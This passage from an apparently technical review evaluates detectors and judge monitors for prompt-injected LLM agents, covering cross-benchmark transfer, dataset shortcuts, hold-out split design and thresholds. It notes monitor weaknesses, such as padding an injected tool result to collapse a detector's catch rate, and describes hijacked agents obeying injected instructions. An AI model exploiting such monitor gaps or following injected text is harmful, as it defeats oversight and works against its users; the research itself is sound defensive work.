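The constant also pushes every session towards an alert. In the five tests with a missing domain, w_A · c was between 1.65 and 1.90. The tool part of the score averages zero over the training data, so a session with only new tools has five to seven times the odds of being an attack that it would have with an average mix of tools. Fewer than one in six training sessions had a tool score that high. If a session's behaviour alone gives a logit of −1, adding 1.75 raises the regression's estimated chance of an attack from 27% to 68%.

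All the values in c are negative, so the constant, which is their weighted sum, can be positive only if tools with negative weights contribute the most. In AgentDrift, then, the use of familiar tools mostly lowers the regression's attack score, and their absence raises it.

The recurrent network has a similar but more severe problem. It represents each tool by a list of numbers learned in training, with one extra list reserved for unknown tools. No AgentDrift training session contains an unknown tool, so the network never learns useful values for that list. Unattacked sessions from a domain missing from training scored on average 6.5 logits higher than unattacked training sessions, while those from the ordinary test set scored 0.5 higher.

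### What dropout repairs

The fault lies in an input that never occurred in training, so Abbasi and colleagues added it to the training data. They retrained the recurrent network with dropout, replacing each tool name with the marker for unknown tools with a probability of 20%. At full coverage the network performed as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.943. At zero coverage its AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% at every level of coverage. For the combined regression, they added a second copy of the training data with all tool counts set to zero. On a missing domain, it then ranked sessions almost exactly as the behaviour-only regression did.

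Dropout can't supply information about what a new tool does, so the recurrent network still loses 0.15 between full and zero coverage. It also doesn't fix every bad threshold. The embedding-based transformer treats a new tool's name as ordinary text, so it has no untrained input for dropout to fix, yet its threshold still failed on missing domains. Resetting a threshold with unlabelled sessions helped only in part.

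The crossing near 50% may be specific to AgentDrift, where leaving out a domain also removes all its tools. When Abbasi and colleagues left out one part of AgentDojo at a time, the combined regression did not consistently perform worse than the behaviour-only one.

If an operator changes only the model, coverage should usually stay high, because the new model chooses from the same list of tools. Coverage would drop if the new model favoured tools that earlier models rarely used, or if the operator updated the tools at the same time. Sanna's agents did the same kinds of work with all six models, so missing tools probably don't explain why those detectors failed.

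### From one benchmark to the other

When Abbasi and colleagues moved the five detectors from AgentDrift to the AgentDojo runs, all scored near chance. The table shows each result next to its within-target control.

| Detector | AUROC after training on AgentDrift | AUROC after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-only regression | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined regression | 0.473 | 0.797 |
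| Recurrent network | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embedding-based transformer | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text classifier | 0.520 | 0.996 |

The right-hand column favors the detectors, because its training and test runs share the same five models, nearly all the same tools and the same attack wordings. When the attackers' goals were new instead of the users' tasks, the two regressions and the recurrent network scored only 0.645 to 0.719, while the text classifier still reached 0.987.

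The two benchmarks differ in almost everything that could matter, so the middle column is not clear evidence of a failure to transfer from Llama to other vendors' models.

| | AgentDrift | AgentDojo runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.3 70B | Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Origin of the sessions | A model's written account of an agent | Recordings of running agents |
| Tools | 103 | 67, of which seven also occur in AgentDrift |
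| Attack text | New wording in nearly every session | A few fixed templates |
| Meaning of "attacked" | At least one step serves the attacker | The attacker's goal passes a check |

Tool coverage is only 7.5%, and about 70% of the AgentDojo runs contain no tool from AgentDrift. Such low coverage would be enough to damage the combined regression and the recurrent network. It can't be the whole explanation, because the behaviour-only regression never uses tool names and also scored only 0.482.

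That regression fails partly because it relies on the length of the tools' results. Its largest weight is on their average length, because attacked sessions in AgentDrift tend to have short results, even in the steps before the attack. Abbasi and colleagues suspect that this is an accident of how Llama wrote the sessions. In AgentDojo, hijacked runs have slightly longer results than harmless ones, so the detector's most important feature makes them look less suspicious. An attacker can also change the length at will. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected result in AgentDrift cut the share of attacks that the combined regression caught from 77.1% to 3.3%.

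The labels also affect the results. AgentDojo includes attacks meant to stop the agent from finishing its task, and it counts them as successful whenever the task is unfinished. The main comparison also leaves out 4,987 runs in which an attack was present but failed. Adding these as unattacked sessions raised the combined regression's AUROC from 0.473 to 0.626, with no change to the detector.

GPT-4o accounted for 81.3% of the hijacked runs, so Abbasi and colleagues tested whether its large share had distorted the result. They reweighted the hijacked runs so that each model had the same share of them as of the harmless runs. The combined regression's AUROC was then 0.486, still at chance, so GPT-4o's share does not explain the failure. The change of model might still contribute to it, because none of the five models wrote any of the AgentDrift sessions. Whatever the weighting, every test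 session comes from a model that was absent from training. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from their evidence which of the differences is responsible.

### Shortcuts in the training data

The text classifier has an AUROC of 0.999 within AgentDrift and 0.996 within AgentDojo, but only 0.520 when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo. Such a drop can occur when a detector learns shortcuts, which are clues that happen to separate the classes in one dataset but have nothing to do with hijacking.

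In AgentDrift the shortcuts come from the way Llama wrote the sessions. It was given a separate prompt for each type of session, with one worked example in each, and it tended to copy from the example. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that 28.9% of the injected texts contain an address at the same invented domain, and that 75.3% of the hard negatives mention the sum of $5,000. Abbasi and colleagues found that even the token "2026" helps separate ordinary sessions from attacked ones, since it occurs in 74.2% of ordinary training sessions but only 4.6% of attacked ones. When they deleted all digits, or the names of people and companies, the text classifier's AUROC changed by at most 0.001, because many other words also differed between the types.

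AgentDojo's attacks reuse a small number of sentences. Five fixed strings occur in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones, and a rule that searches for them separates the two with an AUROC of 0.998. The same strings occur in 94.7% of the failed attacks. The rule therefore detects attempted attacks but provides almost no information about whether the agent complied.

A detector can therefore score high on one of these benchmarks and fail completely on the other. In a second paper, *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) reported an F1 of 0.983 on AgentDrift tasks that their detector had not trained on, but cautioned that the data are synthetic and come from a single model. The audit's embedding-based transformer is a reconstruction of DriftNet's design, because the code was not public. It reached an F1 of 0.973 on the same kind of split, but an AUROC of 0.481 on AgentDojo.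 The original might behave differently, but it trained on the same sessions, with the same shortcuts available.

Prompt classifiers have the same weakness. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts and trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when every dataset contributed to the training data and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out for testing. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and eleven of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can often get the label right by recognising the dataset. The losses in the audit are larger, between 26 and 48 points, but they combine more kinds of change.

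### A monitor with no training on either benchmark

AlignmentCheck, the language-model judge, can't have learned these shortcuts from AgentDrift or AgentDojo, because nobody trained it on sessions from either one. Abbasi and colleagues ran its prompt on two different models. They gave the judge the tools' names and arguments but not the tools' results, so its input never included the injected text.

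On the AgentDojo runs, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. After the same reweighting of the model mix, the Llama version scored 0.940. So the actions in these runs contain a usable sign of hijacking, across five agent models and mostly unfamiliar tools. The trained detectors therefore probably failed because of what they had learned from AgentDrift.

This result doesn't rule out the change of model as a cause of failure, since a monitor that never trained on one model's sessions can't come to depend on that model's habits. It may also overstate the monitor's performance, because Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo recordings from ten models and may have adjusted its wording with those tasks in mind. In that evaluation, the prompt cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6%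 to 2.9%. The monitor also depends on informative tool names. With all tool names hidden in AgentDrift, the Llama version's AUROC dropped from 0.856 to 0.765.

Good ranking did not produce useful alerts. On AgentDojo, the Llama version's standard decision rule flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 9.6%. The Claude version flagged only 3.8% of harmless runs, which would give a precision of 32.0%, but there were so few harmless runs that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31.3% of unattacked sessions, and its precision would be 5.4%, below the Llama version's 7.3%. The number of false alerts depended heavily on both the model behind the monitor and the sessions it checked.

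### The same kind of failure with no agent model at all

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors without using a language model as the agent. The detectors look for injected instructions in the text of a tool's result before an agent sees it. Unlike behavioural attack detectors, they don't examine what the agent does. To get realistic tool results, Liu directly executed the correct tool calls for each benchmark task, first without and then with an attack in the data. Because no language model chose the calls, a change of agent model can't explain any difference in the detectors' results between benchmarks.

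Liu used AgentDojo, the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code answers with inserted instructions. The table shows the share of injections that four of the detectors caught at thresholds that allowed 1% false positives on the same benchmark.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
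| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

A detector's rank on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its rank on another. Liu's rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. False alarms were more consistent. Detectors that often flagged harmless results on AgentDojo also tended to do so on τ-bench, with a correlation of 0.67.

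The training data explain some of this. PIGuard's include 1,116 BIPIA inputs, many of them complete emails or tables of the kind that BIPIA uses for testing. They also include 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but in short prompts rather than tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the τ-bench injections that used one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those that used one of the other nine, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text looked different. Horizon-Labs scored highest on both agent benchmarks. Five of its training sources contain injections into documents or tool results. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attack texts in those five, but they do resemble what an agent's tools return. Liu concludes that these detectors work on inputs that look like their training inputs. The evidence comes mainly from two detectors, because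 the others' developers have not published enough of their training data to check.

### When only the model changes

To isolate the model's effect, a test must change the model and keep the tools and tasks the same. Cho and colleagues did this with predictors of task failure. When they applied a predictor built from one model's records to another model's records, the AUROC fell by between 0.05 and 0.15, depending on the set of tasks. The average AUROC across models was still at least 0.68 on each of the three sets, which is clearly better than chance.

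*OpenClawBench* (2026) contains a similar test for a detector of process anomalies, which are faults in how an agent works. The researchers left one of six models, GPT-OSS 20B, out of the training data and tested the detector on 455 of its sessions. These used the same kinds of controlled tool tasks as the other sessions. The detector's F1 was 0.767, compared with 0.793 for one trained on all six models. It flagged 16.0% of the new model's sessions, the same as the share that contained an anomaly, so its threshold seems to have carried over too.

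These losses are much smaller than the drop to chance that Sanna reported, but neither study involved attacks. The *OpenClawBench* result also comes from a single training run. Its detector was trained on data from five other models, whereas each of Sanna's was trained on data from only one.

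## How should hold-out splits for new models be designed?

A detector that works on the next version of a model may still fail on a model from another vendor. The training data therefore has to exclude every model that counts as new under the claim being tested, and otherwise differ as little as possible from the test data.

### Match the split to the claim

| The detector works on | Keep out of training | Train on |
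|---|---|---|
| the next version of a model | the newest version | its earlier versions and other models |
| another size in a known family | the largest models, then in a second test the smallest | the family's other sizes and other models |
| a new family | every size and version of one family | all other families, including the same vendor's |
| a new vendor | every model from one vendor | models from all other vendors |
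| models released later | every model released after a chosen date | models released before that date |

Leaving out one model at a time supports only a weak claim if close relatives of the test model stay in the training data. In Leong's nine-model test, only GLM-4.7-Flash had no relatives in the training data when held out, because the other eight models came from Alibaba's Qwen line or from OpenAI.

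A fine-tuned model should be held out together with the model it was built from, and a distilled model together with the model whose outputs it was trained on. Related models can come from different vendors. DeepSeek, for example, has released versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen that it trained on outputs of its own R1 model. If these hybrids stay in the training set while DeepSeek's other models are held out, the test is too easy. But holding out all three vendors would leave little to train on, so it's simpler to drop the hybrids from the study.

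It is unclear how much these ties affect a detector. In Sanna's experiment, the best transfer was between two OpenAI models, but its accuracy of 54.0% is only weak evidence that the shared vendor helped. Grouping related models is still the cautious choice. Grouping them unnecessarily loses some training data, but overlooking a tie can make the detector look better on new models than it is.

A split by vendor has its own weakness, because the training data can include models newer than the test model. No operator has those on the day of a switch. Malware researchers had the same problem because programs change over time. TESSERACT, a 2019 study by Pendlebury and colleagues that Abbasi and colleagues cite, showed that splits biased "across space and time" inflate the results of malware classifiers. For agents, a split by release date most closely imitates an operator's real position, since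 some model behaviors drift from one generation to the next.

### What every model has to run

Every model should run the same tasks with the same attacks, tools, harness and settings, and each should contribute both attacked and unattacked sessions. Otherwise the detector can use a model's typical behavior to predict the label, which was a risk in RAS-Eval, where one model produced all the attacks. The models should also run on the same servers where possible. If they can't, running one open-weight model on two hosts gives a rough estimate of how much changing the host alone reduces the detector's performance.

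Sessions from the models being compared should be collected in the same period, and the log should record which version of the model answered. Leong ran the same harmless file-sharing tasks on GPT-4o twice. A classifier flagged 30.6% of the sessions in the first collection and 0.7% in the second, because the agent had almost stopped completing the task, and the share of sessions in which it got as far as sending a document fell from 32.1% to 0.7%. Neither collection recorded the exact model version, so Leong could not determine whether the model had changed. A team that collected one model's sessions in the first period and another's in the second could mistake a change over time for a difference between the two models.

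Logs can also differ by vendor. In the AgentDojo recordings, the identifier that links a tool call to its result is blank in Gemini runs and reused in some GPT runs. An early version of the software that Abbasi and colleagues used matched calls to results by this identifier, so it attached the wrong results to some steps. The corrected version matches them by position.

Filters also need to be checked separately for each model. Abbasi and colleagues dropped all runs with fewer than two tool calls, which removed 77 of the 132 harmless runs by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The remaining harmless runs were longer than usual for that model, and length alone separated hijacked from harmless runs with an AUROC of 0.675.

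The label should depend on what the attack achieved, not on how unusual the session looks. Sanna required every backdoored session to have at least two features more than one standard deviation from the benign average. This is a low bar, because an ordinary session would deviate that far on about 16 of the 51 features if they were normally distributed. A stricter rule of this kind would remove subtle attacks and leave only those that the detector's own features already pick out.

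Unattacked sessions should include both ordinary traffic and harmless sessions that resemble attacks, such as one where a user asks the agent to mail something from its memory. Sessions with a failed attack need a separate label, so that readers can see how the results change when these sessions count as unattacked.

Attacks succeed more often on some models than on others, so an equal number of attempts doesn't produce an equal number of hijacked sessions. The team should count the hijacked and other sessions for each model before computing AUROC. The six models on which Leong reported an AUROC of 1.000 each had about 240 successful attacks and only about 40 other sessions, and in nearly all of those 40 a defence had removed the memory-reading tool. If every attack on a model fails, AUROC can't be computed for that model, and the test can measure only the detector's false-positive rate.

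Evaluators should remove duplicates before splitting the data and keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split. Removing identical logs may not be enough, because different sessions can have identical features. Leong's 2,520 sessions had only 22 distinct combinations of values across 19 features, and a lookup table of those combinations did as well as the detector Leong trained on them, a random forest. The forest's AUROC was 0.990 with random folds and 0.907 when all sessions with the same model and defence were in the same fold. Even then, the same prompts and task templates occurred on both sides of the split.

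In Sanna's data, many tasks could appear in both training and test, because the roughly 200 sessions per model cover only 100 tasks. If each model ran every task once normally and once with a backdoor, a random 80/20 split would leave about 80% of the test sessions with the other session for the same task in training.

### Separating the model from the task

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.93 in a team's usual random test and 0.75 on a new model that was given new tasks. The team can't tell how much of the drop is due to the model and how much is due to the tasks. Changing only the tasks lowered the AUROC of Zavrak's metadata detector by 0.258. A two-by-two comparison, which tests the detector on old and new models with both old and new tasks, separates the two effects.

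| | Tasks seen in training | Tasks unseen |
|---|---|---|
| **Model seen in training** | the usual random test | new tasks only |
| **Model unseen** | new model only | new model and new tasks |

The effect of the model is the difference within the right-hand column:

model effect = AUROC(seen model, unseen tasks) − AUROC(unseen model, unseen tasks).

The left-hand column is less suitable because a detector that has memorised the tasks may also recognise them in a new model's sessions. The loss would then look smaller than it would be on tasks that were not in its training data.

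Both AUROCs should come from the same test sessions, scored by two detectors that differ only in whether their training data includes sessions from the test model. If the test sessions differ, the AUROCs may differ because one model's attacks are easier to detect. The two detectors also need equal amounts of training data, or the one trained on the test model may score higher because it had more data.

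*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) makes a similar comparison for predictors of task success. It held out a third of the tasks in each of three benchmarks and used the same split for all three models, so every test was on unseen tasks. The table shows the AUROC of predictors trained on a single model.

| Trained on | Tested on DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tested on Qwen3-Next-80B | Tested on GPT-5-mini |
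|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.827 | 0.814 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.768 | 0.886 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.776 | 0.820 | 0.861 |

On Qwen's runs, the predictor trained on DeepSeek scores 0.072 lower than the one trained on Qwen itself, which reaches an AUROC of 0.886. Reading along the first row, from DeepSeek to Qwen, shows a drop of only 0.013 because Qwen's results are easier to predict. On average, the AUROC was about 0.86 for a model seen in training and 0.795 for an unseen one, rising to 0.835 when the predictor had trained on both of the other models.

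The loss also depended on the direction of transfer. A predictor trained on DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models, did 0.098 worse on GPT-5-mini, the weakest, than one trained on GPT-5-mini. The loss was 0.051 in the opposite direction. These models belong to different families, but a similar imbalance could occur between large and small models of one family, so it is worth testing both directions.

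Gill and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.795 to 0.835 to the variety of models alone, because the models share the same tasks. But adding the second model also added runs, and may have added usable tasks, since training used only tasks with enough successes and enough failures. Their method also receives eight labelled runs of each test task before it makes any prediction, which an attack detector would not have on the first day of a new model.

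### A worked design

For example, a team could test three sizes of model from each of four vendors on 60 tasks. Each of the 12 models would run every task once with an attack and once without, giving 12 × 60 × 2 = 1,440 sessions. The team would divide the tasks into five blocks of 12, keeping variants of the same task together. Each fold would hold out one vendor and one block.

| | 48 training tasks | 12 held-out tasks |
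|---|---|---|
| **Nine models from three vendors** | 864 sessions, for training | 216 sessions, set aside |
| **Three models from the held-out vendor** | 288 sessions, set aside | 72 sessions, for testing |

There are 4 × 5 = 20 folds, and each of the 1,440 sessions is in the test set exactly once. In every fold, the detector is tested on a vendor and tasks that were absent from its training data.

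To measure the model effect, the team trains a second detector on sessions that include the test vendor's models but not the test tasks. Running all 12 models on the 48 training tasks would produce 1,152 sessions, too many for a fair comparison. The team can divide the 48 tasks into four groups of 12 and leave out a different vendor's sessions in each group. This leaves 864 sessions, with nine models per task, the same as for the first detector. Both detectors then score the same 72 test sessions.

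The 216 sessions set aside from familiar vendors are also useful because they show how the first detector's threshold performs on new tasks with familiar models.

A single fold gives only a rough estimate. If all the attacks succeed, the fold has 36 attacked and 36 unattacked sessions, and the standard error for a true AUROC of 0.85 is about 0.05, using a standard approximation. If only four attacks succeed, the standard error is about 0.12, and the measured AUROC could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. These standard errors are optimistic because they treat the sessions as independent, although the three models share a vendor and run the same 12 tasks.

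Hold-out splits should also hold out the wording of attacks. If every block uses the same few attack sentences, the design tests a detector on new models and tasks but not on new attacks. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how to test several such changes in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. Their detector reads a model's internal activations to tell whether the latest tool result contains an injection. They combined four sets of agent instructions, four groups of AgentDojo tasks and six attacks into 92 usable settings, and trained on eight of them. Separate test sets contained unseen attacks, unseen instructions or unseen task groups. In a "strict" set of 16 settings, all three were unseen. The separate sets can help identify which change a detector handles poorly, while the strict set measures performance when all three change together.

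### Tuning and thresholds

Every choice that affects the detector has to be made without the test sessions, including the features, the size of the network and when to stop training. Dong and colleagues trained a separate detector on each layer of the language model, and their headline AUROCs on the strict set, between 0.934 and 0.979, are for the layer that scored best on that same set. They disclose this and recommend choosing the layer on separate data in practice. Some of these models have more than 60 layers, so the best layer's score is probably partly due to luck.

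A random sample of the training sessions is also a poor basis for tuning, because all of its sessions come from familiar models. This problem is well known in domain generalisation, which studies how to train on some sources of data and perform well on others. Abbasi and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues, who found that accuracy on familiar data usually rises with accuracy on unfamiliar data, and Teney and colleagues, who showed that this relation can reverse. When it does, choosing the detector that does best on familiar models means choosing one that does worse on new models.

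The remedy is to imitate the final test inside the training data. In a fold that holds out vendor D, the team trains on vendors A and B and checks each setting on C, then repeats this leaving out A and then B instead of C. Each inner test should also hold out a task block, which leaves 432 sessions for training and 72 for checking. The team picks the setting that does best across the three inner vendors, retrains on all 864 sessions, and only then uses the test data from D.

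The threshold should also come from the inner tests, because a detector's scores on the sessions it trained on tend to be too favourable. Abbasi and colleagues set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacked training sessions, but their recurrent network caught only 68.2% of attacked sessions in an ordinary test with no change of tools or tasks. With a threshold like this, some of the recall that a detector seems to lose on a new model is already missing on a familiar one.

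If the team wants a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold depends on about four of the 432 unattacked sessions that the nine training models provide across the inner tests. Testing a rate this low requires many more such sessions, which are easy to collect because they need no attack. It is also safer to find the threshold separately for each of the three inner vendors and keep the highest, since a threshold set on all three together could produce far too many false alerts for one of them.

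### Is there a signal to find?

If a detector fails on a new vendor, the within-target control shows whether that vendor's sessions contained a signal it could have detected. In the worked design, the team uses the same recipe to train a detector on the held-out vendor's 288 sessions from the training tasks, then tests it on the usual 72 test sessions.

The control has only a third as much training data as the main detector, so a poor result may mean that 288 sessions are too few. For a direct comparison, the team can also train a transferred detector on 288 sessions from the other vendors. *TokenCast* (2026), which forecasts how many tokens an agent will use, includes a control trained only on the new model's data. It held out each model in turn and split the tasks the same way for every model. In one test, a forecaster trained on three of the new model's tasks had a normalised error of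 1.22. One that had also trained on other models had errors between 1.01 and 1.07 with up to 20 of the new model's tasks. The control's higher error with three tasks therefore did not show that forecasting was impossible.

The team should decide beforehand what counts as a good control. For Abbasi and colleagues, the threshold was evidently an AUROC of 0.80. Their combined regression scored 0.797 within AgentDojo, just below the threshold, but passed once they removed 65 harmless runs of an unusual type. Reporting the actual numbers shows that this case is borderline, which a verdict of "pass" or "fail" would hide.

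In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a hold-out test with a control, though they tested across domains of work rather than models. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to find faults in agents' trajectories, such as wrong tool arguments or pointless repetition. Their data cover mathematics, reasoning, coding, web navigation and embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a simulated physical setting. They held out the embodied tasks and compared three versions of the detector on them.

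| Training | Detection (F1) | Fault located correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.89% | 11.48% |
| The other four domains | 83.09% | 38.25% |
| All five domains | 83.84% | 52.54% |

Detection carried over to the new domain almost completely, but fault localization improved only about two thirds as much as it did with training on all five domains. If Liu and colleagues had reported only detection, readers would have missed the loss in localization.

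The small difference in detection is hard to interpret because the two trained versions had different amounts of training data. In the same study, increasing the training set from 50,000 to 60,000 trajectories lowered the overall F1 from 85.31% to 81.81%, a larger change than the 0.75-point difference between the two versions. Liu and colleagues also held out only one of the five domains, so the result may not apply to the other four.

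They made each faulty trajectory by inserting an error into a correct one and having a language model write the rest, which raises two more problems. Each faulty trajectory closely resembles a correct one in the data, and they do not say that the random split kept such pairs together. If it didn't, the score for training on all five domains may be too high. The same method produced the faulty trajectories in every domain, so a detector could partly rely on the writing style of the model that completed them. Holding out that model would expose this, but holding out a domain would not.

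### Counting models instead of sessions

The worked design has 1,440 sessions and 20 folds but only four vendors, so the sample size for the claim that a detector works on a new vendor is four. More sessions make the result for each of these vendors more precise, but they can't show how much the next vendor will differ. The 12 models are not 12 independent trials either, because a detector may succeed or fail on all of one vendor's models together.

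To calculate the uncertainty, the team first defines failure, for example an AUROC below 0.80 or a false-positive rate above 5% at the fixed threshold. It then counts how many of the n held-out units failed. The Wilson interval contains every true failure rate p that is compatible with the observed share p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With no failures, p̂ is 0. Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p ≤ z²(1 − p)/n, and therefore

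p ≤ z² / (n + z²).

| Units tested, none failed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 49% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 9 | 30% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 35 | 9.9% |

So a detector that worked on all four vendors could still fail on almost half of all vendors. The bound only drops below 10% after 35 units without a failure. These bounds are also a little low when there are only a few units. For six units, the exact binomial method gives 46% instead of 39%.

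Leong's classifier reached an AUROC of 1.000 on six of nine held-out models. If those six count as successes, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 35% to 88%, so the data don't show whether the detector would work on most new models.

Leong's own corrections show how much the choice of unit matters. In one experiment, the harness gave the agent its memories directly, without a logged tool call, and none of 141 successful attacks contained a logged read of the poisoned entry. Treating the attacks as independent gives an upper bound of 2.7% on the rate of such reads. But the attacks came from only nine distinct configurations, and counting those instead raises the bound to 30%. Leong had first counted more configurations because the design listed 36 scenarios, but one of the settings that distinguished them never changed the text of the attack, so there were only 12 different texts.

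A published interval may also describe uncertainty about something other than models. Abbasi and colleagues computed intervals for their AgentDojo results by resampling 117 groups of runs, with the runs in each group sharing a user task. These intervals therefore indicate how much the results might change with other tasks, but not with agents built on other models.

All these calculations assume that the tested models are a random sample of the models an operator might install, which they never are. Researchers choose models that are popular, affordable and available at the time, and next year's models may differ from all of them in the same direction. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the interval, by an amount that no formula can calculate. When there is money for more sessions, adding a fifth vendor usually strengthens the claim more than running another 60 tasks on the same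 four.

### What to report

For each fold, a reader needs the following:

- the exact version, release date and host of every model in training and in the test, and any known ties between them;
- the number of ordinary, attack-like, failed-attack and hijacked sessions for each model, with the number that filters removed;
- the AUROC for each held-out model, beside that of the detector that had seen the model and that of the within-target control;
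- recall and the false-positive rate at the fixed threshold, with the false-positive rate given separately for each kind of unattacked session;
- precision at a stated attack share, such as 1%;
- tool coverage, which should stay near 100% if only the model has changed.

The summary should report the worst model's result as well as the average. If a detector's false-positive rate is 0% on one vendor's model and 10% on another's, the 5% average may look acceptable, but a customer of the second vendor will get false alerts at twice that rate.

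The team should compute AUROC separately for each model within each fold, then average the results. Pooling the raw scores can make a good ranking look poor. Suppose a detector gives one model's unattacked sessions scores around 0.1 and its attacked sessions 0.4, while a second model's sessions score around 0.6 and 0.9. The ranking is perfect for each model, but with equal numbers of sessions in all four groups, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the second model's unattacked sessions score above the first model's attacked ones. The actual problem is that no single threshold suits both models. Pooling scores from different folds can also make a good ranking look poor, since they come from different detectors.

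Pooling can also make a useless detector look good. Suppose one model supplies 90% of the attacked sessions and another supplies 90% of the unattacked ones, and the detector scores every session from the first model above every session from the second, attacked or not. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each model but 0.90 on the pooled sessions, even though it only distinguishes one model from the other.

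## What can protect a model the detector has never seen?

A detector that passed every hold-out test could still fail on the next model, because the tests cover only a few vendors. An operator's options depend on what is available from the new model.

| Available from the new model | What the operator can do | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keep the old detector, or use a fixed rule or a language-model judge | Recall and the false-positive rate |
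| Unlabelled sessions | Move the threshold to get a chosen number of alerts | How many of the alerts are real |
| Sessions known to be harmless | Set a false-positive rate, or learn the model's normal behaviour | Recall |
| Labelled attacks as well | Measure recall and retrain the detector | Recall on other kinds of attack |
| Internal activations and labelled injections | Train a detector on the activations | Whether the agent obeyed the injection |

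### Keeping the old detector

A detector can keep catching attacks on new models while its false-positive rate changes completely. Leong trained a random forest on sessions from nine open-weight models, then applied it without retraining to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models in a different harness. It caught 186 of 188 successful attacks. These attacks require the agent to read its memory before it sends anything, and the forest responds to that step.

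In harmless sessions, some models check their memory before acting far more often than others. Leong asked 13 models to email a status update to their team. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually checked their memory first, and the forest flagged 76% to 100% of their sessions. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini sent the email without checking, and the forest flagged none of their sessions. An operator who switched from GPT-4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the same detector would go from no false alerts on this task to false alerts in at least three quarters of sessions.

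How often a model searches its memory before sending also depends on its tools. When Leong replaced a memory tool that looks up exact keys with one that searches by meaning, GPT-4.1 did this in 82.5% of harmless sessions. So a false-positive rate measured for a model in one harness may be wrong in another.

AlignmentCheck needs no training sessions, but its best threshold also varies. When Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold on AgentDojo runs instead of AgentDrift sessions, its recall on AgentDojo fell by 7.5 percentage points and its false-positive rate fell by 6.4 points.

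### Resetting the threshold on unlabelled sessions

If a detector flagged 5% of the old model's sessions, the operator can score a sample of the new model's sessions and move the threshold until the detector flags 5% of them. The operator doesn't need to know which sessions are attacks. This works well when the new model raises or lowers all scores by about the same amount.

Abbasi and colleagues reset the threshold using 200 unlabelled sessions from domains missing from the training data. At the old threshold, the combined regression flagged between 50.3% and 72.2% of unattacked sessions, depending on the domain. The reset lowered its average false-positive rate to between 21.7% and 31.2%, still above the 19.2% it had on familiar domains.

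The recurrent network lost most of its recall after the reset. Calculated for a 2% attack rate, its recall was only 12.3% to 27.3% on new domains, compared with 68.2% on familiar ones. At that attack rate, its original threshold gave 58 alerts per 1,000 familiar sessions. With the same number of alerts on a new domain, it would catch about two to five of the 20 attacks, and more than 50 alerts would be false. The network was worse at ranking attacks above normal sessions on new domains, and changing the threshold cannot correct that.

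The test changed the domain and tools, but not the model. A reset might work better when only the model changes, if the ranking still holds.

Even a perfect ranking leaves a limit. If a detector flags a share a of all sessions and a share π are attacks, then

recall ≤ a / π.

A threshold that flags 0.1% of sessions can't catch more than a tenth of the attacks when 1% of sessions are attacked. If attacks become more common while the operator collects the sample, the threshold will also be too high and hide the increase.

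A sample of 200 sessions is also small. With a target of 58 alerts per 1,000 sessions, only about 12 sessions in the sample lie above the threshold, so the true alert rate could easily be between 3% and 9%.

### Learning the new model's normal behaviour

An operator can also build a detector from sessions known to be harmless, without any examples of attacks. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes a firewall that learns which sequences of tool calls are normal and blocks any call outside those sequences before the tool runs.

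The firewall combines each tool name with the names of up to three preceding calls to form a state:

sⱼ = (tⱼ; tⱼ₋₃, tⱼ₋₂, tⱼ₋₁).

If one state follows another in a harmless session, the firewall permits that transition and records the arguments of the new call. It uses these arguments to set limits for later calls. A number must lie within the observed range, widened by 5%, and an option from a fixed list must have occurred before. Free text must have an embedding close to the average embedding of earlier texts. File paths and other sensitive arguments must match an earlier value exactly.

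The firewall then deletes states with fewer than three recorded onward steps, because they are too rare to give reliable limits. Taken literally, this rule would also delete the last call of most sessions, which has no onward step, so the software presumably handles endings differently. The result is a deterministic finite automaton, in which the current state and the next tool lead to at most one new state.

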